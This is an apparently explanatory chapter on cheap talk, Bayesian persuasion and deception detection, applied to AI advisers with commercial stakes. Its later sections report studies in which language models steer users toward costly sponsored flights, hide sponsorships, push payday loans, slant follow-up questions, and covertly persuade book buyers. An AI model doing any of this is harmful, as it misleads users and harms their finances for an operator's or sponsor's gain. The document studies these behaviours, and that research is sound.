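*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partial remedy called the ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph). An agent can notice that an opponent's behaviour doesn't match any type of opponent it can model, even if it cannot work out what the opponent is doing. The ℵ-IPOMDP adds two tests to the agent's ordinary reasoning and runs them every round on each of these types.

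The first test compares the opponent's actions with those the type would typically produce. One version uses gzip, a common file compression program. A long run of identical offers compresses much better than random offers, so a sender that claims to be random but keeps repeating itself fails the test. The second test checks whether the agent's total reward lies within the range it would expect against that type.

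The agent rules out any type that fails either test for the rest of the game. Once no types are left, it stops relying on its model and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, this means the receiver rejects every further offer. The receiver loses money too, but a sender that reasons at a deeper level can predict this response and has a reason to avoid provoking it.

Without the tests, the deceptive level-1 sender kept 40% to 70% more than the level-0 receiver expected, depending on how much the sender insisted on keeping. With the tests, the sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total plausible. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

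A lower ratio does not mean that the receiver earned more. Against one of the deceptive senders, the receiver earned less than half as much under some settings as it did without the tests. Under strict settings, the receiver also mistook truly random senders for deceivers and ended a game that would have given it some reward. No single setting worked best against every sender. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome is fairer but may be less lucrative.

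They also tried the method in a zero-sum game. Chance selects one of two games, and the row player may know which, but the column player never does. Both players choose at the same time and learn their earnings only at the end. The table shows what the column player pays the row player.

| Game and row | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
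| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the players are in game 1 and the row player knows it. A simple row player picks the top row, so a level-0 column player infers that it is game 1, picks the middle column and loses nothing. A level-1 row player picks the bottom row to suggest game 2, and the level-0 column player then picks the left column and loses 4. A level-2 column player recognises the bluff, picks the right column while the row player is still bluffing, and gains 2.

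The level-1 row player cannot model an opponent who sees through its bluff, so it attributes the opponent's odd choices to chance. With the typical-behaviour test, it notices that these choices do not fit a level-0 player and switches to the top row, which has the better worst case. The level-2 player's best choice is then the middle column, and neither side gains. In this game, this remedy removes the deeper player's advantage by making the outmatched player stop bluffing.

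A deeper opponent that knows the remedy's tests can adjust its behaviour to just pass them, as the senders did. The tests also can't distinguish deception from an honest mistake or a fault in the agent's own model, and they may even react to an opponent who is more generous than expected. Total rejection is a harsh response to any of these, and the journal version of the paper mentions other responses, such as exploring to build a new model of the opponent.

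A person is in the outmatched player's position when an AI system predicts her better than she predicts it. Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism could check a language model's output for signs of manipulation, but they tested only simulated players in these two games. The mechanism also needs repeated contact and a good idea of what normal behaviour looks like. A shopper who asks a chatbot about one laptop has neither, although a company that reviews thousands of the chatbot's recommendations might have both.

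### How deeply people reason

People probably reason only a few levels deep. In their paper on the buyer and seller, Alon and colleagues cite an estimate by Camerer and colleagues that people reason to an average depth of 1.6 levels. The estimate comes from cognitive-hierarchy models, which usually start counting at 0, so it does not correspond directly to levels that start at −1. The average also does not show how much people differ or whether the same person reasons more deeply in some situations.

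The advice experiments described earlier also suggest that people model each other to a limited depth. Many judges in the Stick Contest seem to have considered why a contestant showed a weak stick, but most of Ballyk's advisers did not at first allow for a wary listener. People may therefore be more likely to ask why a speaker chose a message than to expect listeners to ask the same about their own messages.

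People also differ as speakers. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites research in which some people told the truth and others lied, whatever the consequences for themselves. It also reports that people are generally poor at detecting deception, and describes a theory that they assume by default that others are honest. This fits shallow reasoning but is weak evidence for it, since a listener who perfectly understands a liar's motives may still be unable to tell whether a particular statement is false.

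When speakers vary this much, a listener may do better to allow for several levels than to assume one. Alon and colleagues suggest extending their agents in this way, so that each considers opponents from all the levels below its own. Suppose the shopper thinks her adviser is equally likely to be truthful or to add 100 euros, and that his figure gives her no clue which. If she subtracts 50, she will be wrong by 50 every time. If she assumes either possibility, she will be exactly right half the time and wrong by 100 the other half. When the harm grows with the square of the error, subtracting 50 causes half as much harm on average as assuming either possibility.

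## What can be communicated when both sides reason fully

An adviser may add 100 euros because he expects the listener to take him literally, when in fact she subtracts 100. In an equilibrium, neither side makes this kind of mistake. The speaker chooses his best message given how the listener actually responds, and she interprets each message correctly given how he actually chooses it. She may still be unsure about the state.

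A recursion can sometimes reach an equilibrium if it runs for long enough. For example, suppose the shopper asks how much to spend on a laptop, and the right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 euros. Her adviser now wants her to spend 120 euros more than the right amount, and can say only "low" or "high". A literal listener takes "low" to mean less than 500 and "high" to mean more than 500, so she spends 250 or 750. The adviser says "high" whenever the right amount is above 380, because his target is then closer to 750 than to 250.

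A listener who knows this spends 190 after "low" and 690 after "high", and the adviser responds by moving his dividing line down to 320. The next round moves it to 290. Each round halves the remaining distance to 260, where the line stops moving. She then spends 130 after "low" and 630 after "high", and an adviser who sees that the right amount is exactly 260 wants her to spend 380, which is equally far from both. Agents who stop after two or three rounds end up between the literal meaning of the words and the equilibrium.

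When the adviser can name any figure, as on the exaggeration ladder, the recursion never ends. In equilibrium, the listener therefore cannot learn the exact amount from what the adviser says, only something vaguer.

### How vague the adviser has to be

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a biased speaker can communicate by cheap talk. In the standard example, the state s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its own target:

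Listener's loss: (a − s)²

Speaker's loss: (a − s − b)²

If a speaker prefers the higher of two actions in one state, he also prefers it in every higher state. His messages therefore divide the scale into intervals, with endpoints t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1, and each message reveals only which interval contains the state. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation in three steps.

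A listener who knows only the interval does best to choose its midpoint:

a_j = (t_{j−1} + t_j) / 2

A speaker whose state lies exactly on a dividing point must be indifferent between the actions on either side. Otherwise speakers just next to that point would prefer to send the other message. His target is therefore halfway between the two actions:

t_j + b = (a_j + a_{j+1}) / 2

Substituting the midpoints into this equation and rearranging gives

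t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the first has length ℓ₁ and there are N of them, the lengths add up to Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. So

ℓ₁ = [1 − 2bN(N − 1)] / N

The first interval must have a positive length, which requires N(N − 1) < 1/(2b). The largest whole number that satisfies this is

N_max = ⌈−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

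With b = 0.12, the square root is 4.20 and the expression inside the brackets is 1.60, so there can be at most two intervals. The first has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the second 0.74, and the listener's actions are 0.13 and 0.63. This is the "low" and "high" equilibrium again, measured in thousands of euros. A third message would not help, because the first of three intervals would have negative length.

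| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Dividing points | Listener's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.29 |

(The typical error is the square root of the listener's average loss.)

Even a bias of 1% of the scale (b = 0.01) leaves only seven distinguishable messages, and they differ in precision. The lowest interval covers 2% of the scale and the highest covers 26%. An adviser who wants the shopper to spend more can be specific when he recommends a small amount, because if he were exaggerating, he would have named a larger one.

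With two intervals, the formula for the first length becomes 1/2 − 2b, which reaches zero at b = 1/4. When b is 1/4 or more, the adviser can communicate nothing. Even if the right amount were zero, he would want the shopper to spend at least 250 euros, so he would like zero no better than 500, the amount she spends when she knows nothing. A message for small amounts therefore can't work, because he would never have a reason to send it.

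### Ignoring the adviser is always an equilibrium

Communication can also fail when b is small. If the shopper ignores everything the adviser says, the adviser has no reason to choose his words carefully and may as well speak at random. Then she is right to ignore him. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists at every level of bias, even zero.

Between babbling and the finest division there is one equilibrium for each number of intervals, so b = 0.01 allows seven in all. Being right about each other does not tell the two sides which of these they are in. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, both sides prefer the one with the most intervals if they compare them before the speaker learns the state. They also show that the listener does better in it when the two sides' preferences are more alike. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and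 Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that interval equilibria exist, but the theorem itself is correct.)

The adviser may change his mind once he knows the state. If the right amount is 380 euros and b is 120, he wants her to spend 500. She would spend 500 if she ignored him, but in the two-interval equilibrium she hears "high" and spends 630.

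On average, though, vagueness hurts him as much as it hurts her. With b = 0.12, his average loss in the two-interval equilibrium is 0.050 and hers is 0.035. If he always told the truth and she believed him, his would fall to 0.014 and hers to zero. He would gladly promise to be honest, but she shouldn't rely on the promise, because he would want to break it once he saw the right amount.

### The prosecutor who can commit

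Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) studies speakers who can make such a promise binding. The speaker chooses a policy before learning the state, the listener sees the policy, and the speaker must then report whatever it produces.

In the main example of "Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She minds both errors equally, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, for example by choosing which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full result.

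Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always finds the truth leads her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with one that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones.

| Defendant | Reported "guilty" | Reported "innocent" | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Innocent | 30% | 40% | 70% |
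| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Half of the defendants reported as guilty are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The prosecutor has not fooled the judge. She puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the true share of guilty defendants. Bayes' rule requires her beliefs to be correct on average, so the prosecutor can choose only how they spread around that average. She convicts only if her probability of guilt is at least 0.5, so he can win convictions in at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of cases.

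The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She makes the right decision in 70% of cases (30% correct convictions and 40% correct acquittals), as often as if she acquitted everyone without investigating. Commitment would help the shopper much more. Her adviser wants her to spend 120 euros more than the right amount, whatever that amount is, so he would commit to complete honesty. The prosecutor wants the same verdict in every case, so he commits to as little honesty as the judge will tolerate.

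If the prosecutor could say anything he liked after seeing the result, he would always say "guilty", the judge would ignore him, and he would get no convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that no other form of communication benefits a speaker more than a binding policy, so their model gives an upper limit on persuasion even when it is doubtful that the speaker can commit.

### Can an AI adviser commit?

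Hasani Balyani and colleagues, who built a test of language models on the cheap-talk game, argue that cheap talk is the right model for AI advisers because such an adviser usually speaks after seeing the relevant facts, and it cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders have verified.

The opposite case rests on the conditions under which Kamenica and Gentzkow, who were not writing about AI, consider commitment realistic. Their examples include a school that adopts a coarse grading scale and an agency that chooses a scoring procedure for hospitals. Both learn the facts of each case before they report on it, but they have already fixed the rule that turns facts into reports. Similarly, a chatbot's developer and operator use training and instructions to set how likely it is to give each reply in each situation, and they then use the same system to advise millions of people. An auditor could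 run thousands of test cases on it and measure how often it recommends products that don't suit the customer, which would be much harder with a human salesman. Kamenica and Gentzkow also mention reputation as an informal kind of commitment, and a company with millions of customers has a reputation to protect.

The hospital example weakens the first argument for cheap talk, since a speaker can commit to a policy and still speak after seeing the case. The second argument is much stronger, because a fixed policy doesn't work as a commitment if it is secret.

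A chatbot's operator can be in the prosecutor's position. Suppose the operator earns a commission on every sale, three in ten laptops would suit a shopper, and she buys a laptop if it is at least 50% likely to suit her. If she can see that the chatbot recommends every suitable laptop and three in seven of the others, she follows its advice and buys 60% of the laptops she asks about. If she can't see the policy, even one fixed months before she arrived, her response can't depend on it, so the operator gains by having the chatbot recommend everything. She should expect this and buy nothing.

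Real operators probably fall between no commitment and full commitment. They may publish a policy and later change the instructions without telling anyone. Frechette (2017) describes a similar experiment, in which the speaker chooses a policy that the listener can see, then learns the state and may secretly revise the policy. The listener receives a message from the announced policy with probability ρ and from the revised one otherwise. At ρ = 0 this is cheap talk, and at ρ = 1 it is Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

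If the laptop operator recommends every laptop whenever it revises its policy, then even a perfectly honest announced policy produces wrong recommendations for a share 1 − ρ of unsuitable laptops. The shopper tolerates wrong recommendations for at most three in seven of them, so she follows the advice only if ρ is at least 4/7, or about 57%. Above that threshold, the operator can still sell to her 60% of the time by announcing a more honest policy to offset the risk of revision. At ρ = 0.8, for instance, it can announce wrong recommendations for only two in seven of the unsuitable laptops. Commitment can therefore work even when it is far from certain, but in this example it has no value below the threshold.

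Wanting people to follow its advice may also make an adviser behave as if it were committed. *Influence Motivated Communication* (Mutluer, 2025) models an expert who knows whether a product is good and gains β if the consumer buys it, plus a further 1 if she follows the review's recommendation, whether that is to buy or not. Good and bad products are equally common, and the consumer's own opinion is right with probability p. If β is less than p/(1 − p), then in the only informative equilibrium the expert praises every good product and a share (1 − p)/p of the bad ones. An expert who cared only about sales but could commit would do the same.

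With p = 0.75, the expert praises one bad product in three. A consumer who hears praise but has a poor opinion of the product then thinks it is exactly 50% likely to be good, and she buys some of the time. Mutluer's examples are influencers and political advisers, but an AI system rewarded in training for getting its recommendations accepted might have a similar motive. The result depends on the expert not knowing the consumer's opinion. If her opinion is public, the expert repeats it and she learns nothing, which is a concern for users who tell a chatbot what they think before asking for advice.

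Cheap talk seems the better model for a single shopper who cannot see the operator's instructions. Commitment fits better when a regulator or an independent tester examines a version of the system, publishes how often it gives wrong recommendations, and can tell whether the operator is still using that version. Even then, a listener can know the policy perfectly and still gain nothing from the advice, as the judge's example shows.

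### People say more than equilibrium allows

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory on students at UCLA. In the game, the speaker sees a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sends the listener a message about it. The listener then chooses an action from 1 to 9. The listener earns most if the action matches the number, and the speaker earns most if the action is higher than the number by b. Partners changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

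In the most informative equilibrium, the speaker reveals the exact number when b is 0.5. He reveals only whether it is at most 3 when b is 1.2, only whether it is 1 when b is 2, and nothing when b is 4. The table compares the correlations in that equilibrium with those in the experiment.

| Bias b | State and message: predicted | Actual | Message and action: predicted | Actual | State and action: predicted | Actual |
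|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But whenever the theory predicted vague messages, speakers revealed more than it predicted and listeners relied more on what they heard. Economists call this over-communication. It persisted when the researchers changed the payoffs, and when they gave speakers a random number 10% of the time, which suggests that listeners were not simply deferring to someone with better information.

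Listeners trusted speakers more than they would in equilibrium, and at b = 4 they also trusted them more than these speakers deserved.

| Message (b = 4) | Share of messages | Average state | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 9% | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 14% | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 14% | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 57% | 6.0 | 6.6 |

After every message except "1", the average action was too high, which is the direction the speakers wanted. Listeners earned 66 points on average, but would have earned about 72 by ignoring the messages and always choosing 5. The messages did contain useful information, however. Cai and Wang's counts imply that a listener who chose the best action for each message would have earned about 77.

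### Which model explains the experiments

The equilibrium correctly predicts the effect of a larger bias, and its prediction for average earnings is close. At b = 4, participants earned 51.4 points on average, compared with a predicted 50.5. The averages are close partly because two errors offset each other, with speakers earning 7 points more than predicted and listeners 6 points less.

Finite-level models explain over-communication more directly. Lafky, Lai and Lim point out that these models usually start from a speaker who tells the truth. Reasoning all the way to equilibrium would remove the effect of that starting point, but a few steps remove only part of it. The dividing line of the adviser with two messages was likewise still 30 euros from equilibrium after three rounds.

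The messages also seem to come from people reasoning at different levels. When speakers in the b = 4 condition said "5", the number was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in 29%, but 3 in only 16%. A mixture of people who tell the truth and people who add 4 would produce that pattern, because the first group says "5" when the number is 5 and the second when it is 1. Some listeners subtracted 4 from what they heard. Cai and Wang could assign about 75% of participants to one of these types, and the mixture of types, with some random noise, matched the earnings and correlations quite well.

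A different model also fits the data well. In a quantal response equilibrium, each side has correct beliefs about the other but sometimes makes mistakes, and mistakes that lower its payoff more are rarer, much as in the softmax rule. People who over-communicate may therefore understand each other well but choose imprecisely.

Experience did not bring participants closer to equilibrium either. One group played 31 rounds with b = 4, and neither side's earnings showed a clear trend towards the equilibrium prediction. This is also hard to explain with finite-level models, since one might expect a listener who is regularly misled to move up a level.

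Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, also observed over-communication among Taiwanese participants and could again sort them into levels. Play came closer to equilibrium in a simpler version with three states, so the difficulty of the game may explain some of the departure from equilibrium. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of experiments support the prediction that a larger bias reduces communication, but give little or no support to the prediction that speakers divide the scale into intervals. Speakers instead tend to add something to the true number, though not consistently.

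Equilibrium is therefore more useful for predicting how a change in the adviser's stake will affect communication than for interpreting what a particular adviser says. A shopper who heard "800" from a moderately biased adviser and treated it as one of two possible messages would discard information that most people in these experiments revealed.

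## AI advisers that serve a sponsor or an operator

The speakers in Cai and Wang's experiment wanted a higher action because the researchers paid them for it. An AI adviser's stake usually comes from the company that runs it, which may earn money from advertisers or sales. That stake can affect which product the system recommends and what it asks the user beforehand.

### Advertising in assistants

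In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*, ads would appear below an answer when a product matched the conversation. OpenAI promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answer, and not let them influence it. It also promised to show no ads to users it believed to be minors, or in conversations about sensitive topics such as health and politics. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people which product to buy.

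By October, ChatGPT carried ads in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Only users on the Free and low-cost Go plans see the ads. OpenAI repeated its promise about answers that month when it announced ads beside user-generated images, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026).

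An assistant can have a commercial stake without carrying ads. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that shopping and travel assistants from companies such as Amazon, Expedia and Booking.com also have to balance the user's satisfaction against the company's profit.

In these models, a ChatGPT answer and the ad below it come from two speakers. The ad is labeled, so the shopper knows that the second speaker is an advertiser and can discount what it says. If OpenAI keeps its promise, a laptop recommendation in the answer is as informative as it would be without the ad, but she can't check from her own conversation whether OpenAI is keeping it. Even if it did, OpenAI would have an indirect stake, since it can show more ads when conversations turn to things advertisers sell.

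The two speakers may become harder to tell apart. Sims reports in *ChatGPT is getting ads soon, starting with free users* that, in the launch plan, a button below an ad opened a second chat window where users could ask about the product. In September OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses. In October it announced that it was exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026). In a sponsored chat the AI system speaks for the advertiser, and users need to know that before they can allow for it.

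### Language models in the cheap-talk game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested how language models communicate when they have a stake in the outcome by giving eight of them the adviser's role in Crawford and Sobel's game. The researchers told each model the state, its bias b and the payoff rule, and the model then sent a short message. The listener was a statistical program that had learned from the same model's other messages which states usually went with which messages. The study covered five levels of bias and several versions of the instructions, with 200 states for each combination, and used 39,569 calls to the models.

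The researchers measured informativeness by mutual information, scaled from 0 (the messages reveal nothing about the state) to 1 (they reveal it fully) and rounded to the nearest 0.05. The table compares the models' average with the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias b | Informativeness in equilibrium | Informativeness of the models' messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
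| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Like the students in Cai and Wang's experiment, the models revealed less information as the bias grew, but always more than the equilibrium allows. Instructions that stressed honesty and instructions to maximise the model's own payoff produced similar results.

The models typically announced the state plus their bias, like the level-1 speaker on the exaggeration ladder, whereas the equilibrium requires vague messages. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it, so exaggerating to her gains the model nothing.

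The statistical program could make this correction because it had a record of the model's messages alongside the true states. A shopper who asks one question has no such record, so if a model recommends spending 620 euros, she cannot tell whether that is the right amount or whether the model has added 120 to 500.

The results don't show that the models are honest either, because revealing the state is also more profitable than being vague when the listener has learned to correct for the exaggeration. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment therefore can't show what the models would do if vagueness were more profitable.

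The researchers also told the eight models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. With this hint, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. The hint raised the model's own loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

To see whether the models were calculating the intervals, the researchers also gave them a false hint, a number that was too high by two and for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false hint and stated the true intervals in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 had stated the correct intervals in 65% to 80% of its messages when given the right hint, but it may have been either calculating them or applying a textbook formula to whatever number it was given.

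The first analysis of these hinted messages was badly wrong. The researchers' program read the first number in each message as an amount, so it treated "Interval 7" as 7 and "between 0.51 and 0.74" as 0.51 on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, but the program found only two distinguishable messages and an informativeness of 0.17. After the correction, it found six distinguishable messages and an informativeness of 0.54. The researchers discovered the mistake by reading the messages themselves, and they report both versions. The main finding depends less on this correction, because without the hint the models mostly sent bare numbers, which the original program could read.

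The study is a preprint by five researchers, three of whom list no institution. It should carry less weight than a result that other groups have repeated, but the researchers have published the code and every message, so anyone can check the analysis. They left one model, Llama-3.3-70B, out of the averages because 16% of its messages broke the required format.

### The sponsored flight

Wu and colleagues studied a situation closer to the shopper's. They gave 23 models the job of a flight-booking assistant. They told each model that the company earned a commission on some airlines and suggested, without insisting, that it give those airlines priority. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model could offer a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random in each trial, so a model's existing bias for or against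 an airline could not explain the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and the researchers recorded whether the assistant brought up a sponsored alternative and, if so, whether it mentioned the sponsorship. The table gives averages for five of the models.

| Model | Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight without saying it was sponsored |
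|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

(The second column counts only replies in which the model brought up a sponsored flight.)

Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of these models to recommend the expensive flight and the most likely to leave out the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast showed the opposite pattern, so a user who trusted whichever of the two disclosed its sponsors more openly would trust the one more likely to recommend the expensive flight.

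To find out what drove the recommendations, Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the user's wealth, and fitted an equation of this form to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = k + g_L · D_L + g_S · D_S

Here D_L is how choosing the sponsored flight affects the user, measured by the extra cost as a share of her wealth, and D_S is the commission the company earns on it. The weights g_L and g_S measure how much each affects the model's recommendation, much as benevolence (λ) divides an adviser's concern between the listener's reward and his own. The constant k is the model's tendency to recommend the sponsored flight independent of both.

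Most models responded to the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission, although it ranged from 1% to 20%. The researchers caution that some models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a larger commission could hardly raise the rate. Still, the constant was high for most models, which suggests that the instruction to favour a sponsor had a large effect by itself. In the example with two laptops, the shopper discounted the adviser's words according to the size of his commission. With an AI adviser, the size may be a poor guide, and she most needs to know whether it has been instructed to favour a sponsor.

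Models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). Reasoning before answering widened this gap, raising the rate for richer users by about 18 percentage points on average and lowering it for poorer ones by about 9, though the fall was not statistically significant.

Many models favoured the user more when the researchers told them to act only in the customer's interest, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini did not, and often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even with that instruction. *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) studies the same issue by changing whom a shopping agent acts for, according to Li (2026) in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*. According to Wadi and Ma's subtitle, assigning a role induces sponsorship bias.

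In another test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. These lenders offer short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested one in at most 1% of replies. The nine other models tested did so in at least 60%, although the condition about the user's benefit gave them an easy reason not to.

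Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on ten openly available models and on two of the original 23. The ten recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average and the other two 53%, so the broad result does not depend on one group's choice of models. Both figures fell to 1% or less when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table.

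Because the stake came entirely from the instructions, these experiments measure how readily a model serves its operator's interest, not whether it favours companies on its own. Wu and colleagues note that an operator could also train a model to have such a stake, but they did not test this.

### Biased numbers and slanted recommendations

The models in the cheap-talk game revealed almost everything, while most of the booking assistants steered users towards a bad deal. The choice of models does not fully explain this difference, because GPT-4o was in both studies. As a booking assistant, it brought up the sponsored flight in 66% to 92% of the conversations in which the user had asked for a different flight.

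Part of the explanation is that a listener can correct a biased number more easily than a biased choice. Suppose the sponsored laptop is worth between 100 euros less and 100 euros more to the shopper than its rival, with every difference equally likely, and the adviser always adds 50 euros in the sponsor's favour. If she asks how much better the sponsored laptop is, she can subtract 50 from his answer and learn the exact difference. If she asks which laptop to buy, he names the sponsored one unless it is worth at least 50 euros less to her, and his answer gives her no number to correct. He recommends the sponsored laptop 75% of the time, and it is the better one in only two-thirds of those cases.

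The source of the model's stake also differed between the studies. In the game, a rule assigned the model a payoff that it never received. The booking assistant's operator gave it a suggestion, and developers train models to follow operators' instructions. This difference may well matter more than the form of the message, but neither study varied the source of the stake while keeping the rest of the task the same.

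The models in the game named inflated numbers, whereas the booking assistants got their facts right. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. The assistants steered users by what they brought up, how they described it and what they left out. When Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a sponsored flight, it described it more favourably than the flight the user had asked for 96% of the time. Since the airlines were sponsored at random, an impartial assistant would do this at most half the time. On average, assistants omitted the price in 21% of these replies, mostly because of a few weaker models, and the sponsorship in 65%. (Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the replies.)

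The booking assistant resembles the seller who chooses which true report to show. Both would pass a test that looks only for false statements. Omitting the sponsorship is especially harmful because a user who doesn't know about it has no reason to ask what else the assistant could have recommended.

### Steering by the choice of question

An assistant can favour a sponsor through the questions it asks, before it recommends anything. Li gives an example with two pairs of headphones, in which pair A scores 9 out of 10 on one feature and 4 on comfort. Pair B scores 4 on that feature, 10 on comfort, and costs slightly more. Both score 6 on battery life. The maker of B is the sponsor, so the assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?"

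Suppose a shopper gives the first feature 68% of the weight in her decision, comfort 22% and battery life 10%. She truthfully answers "comfort", and a recommender that knows only this answer picks B. By her weights, A is worth 0.76 and B only 0.53. Another shopper, who gives comfort 68% and the first feature 22%, answers the same way, but B is better for her, at 0.80 to A's 0.53. The two conversations have the same question, answer and recommendation, so nobody who reads them can tell which shopper got bad advice.

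Li tested this in 40 simulated cases. One model, GPT-6 Sol, asked the question, and a simulated shopper answered honestly. A separate recommender, which had no information about which product was sponsored, then chose a product.

| Instruction to the model asking the question | Recommender chose the sponsored product |
|---|---|
| Ask about a useful trade-off | 40% |
| The platform benefits from one product, but remain helpful | 40% |
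| Ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's | 70% |

The sponsored product was best in 40% of cases. The targeted questions led to a worse choice in 12 of the 40 cases and a better one in none. Replacing the recommender with a simple Bayesian program produced much the same effect, so the recommender's reasoning was not the cause.

The mild incentive changed no recommendations, whereas a mild suggestion swayed most of the booking assistants. Perhaps models do not readily steer people by asking questions, or perhaps GPT-6 Sol is more careful than the models in the flight test. Li's study cannot show which explanation is right. It has a single author, the shoppers are simulated, and in every case one product is strong on the first feature and the other on the second.

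It does show that a test of the recommender alone would find nothing wrong, because the recommender had no stake and drew a sensible conclusion from what it knew. When Li had another model review 20 of the targeted conversations, it judged all 20 recommendations consistent with the shopper's answer, including five that were clearly worse for her than the best option. The model caught the problem only when asked whether the question had covered the real trade-off. A vigilant shopper would likewise have to ask why the assistant asked about battery life, which was the same for both pairs.

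### Effects on human buyers

Models can steer recommendations without changing what people buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked one book in five as sponsored and did not tell most participants.

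Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22% | 3% |
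| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 41% | 10% |

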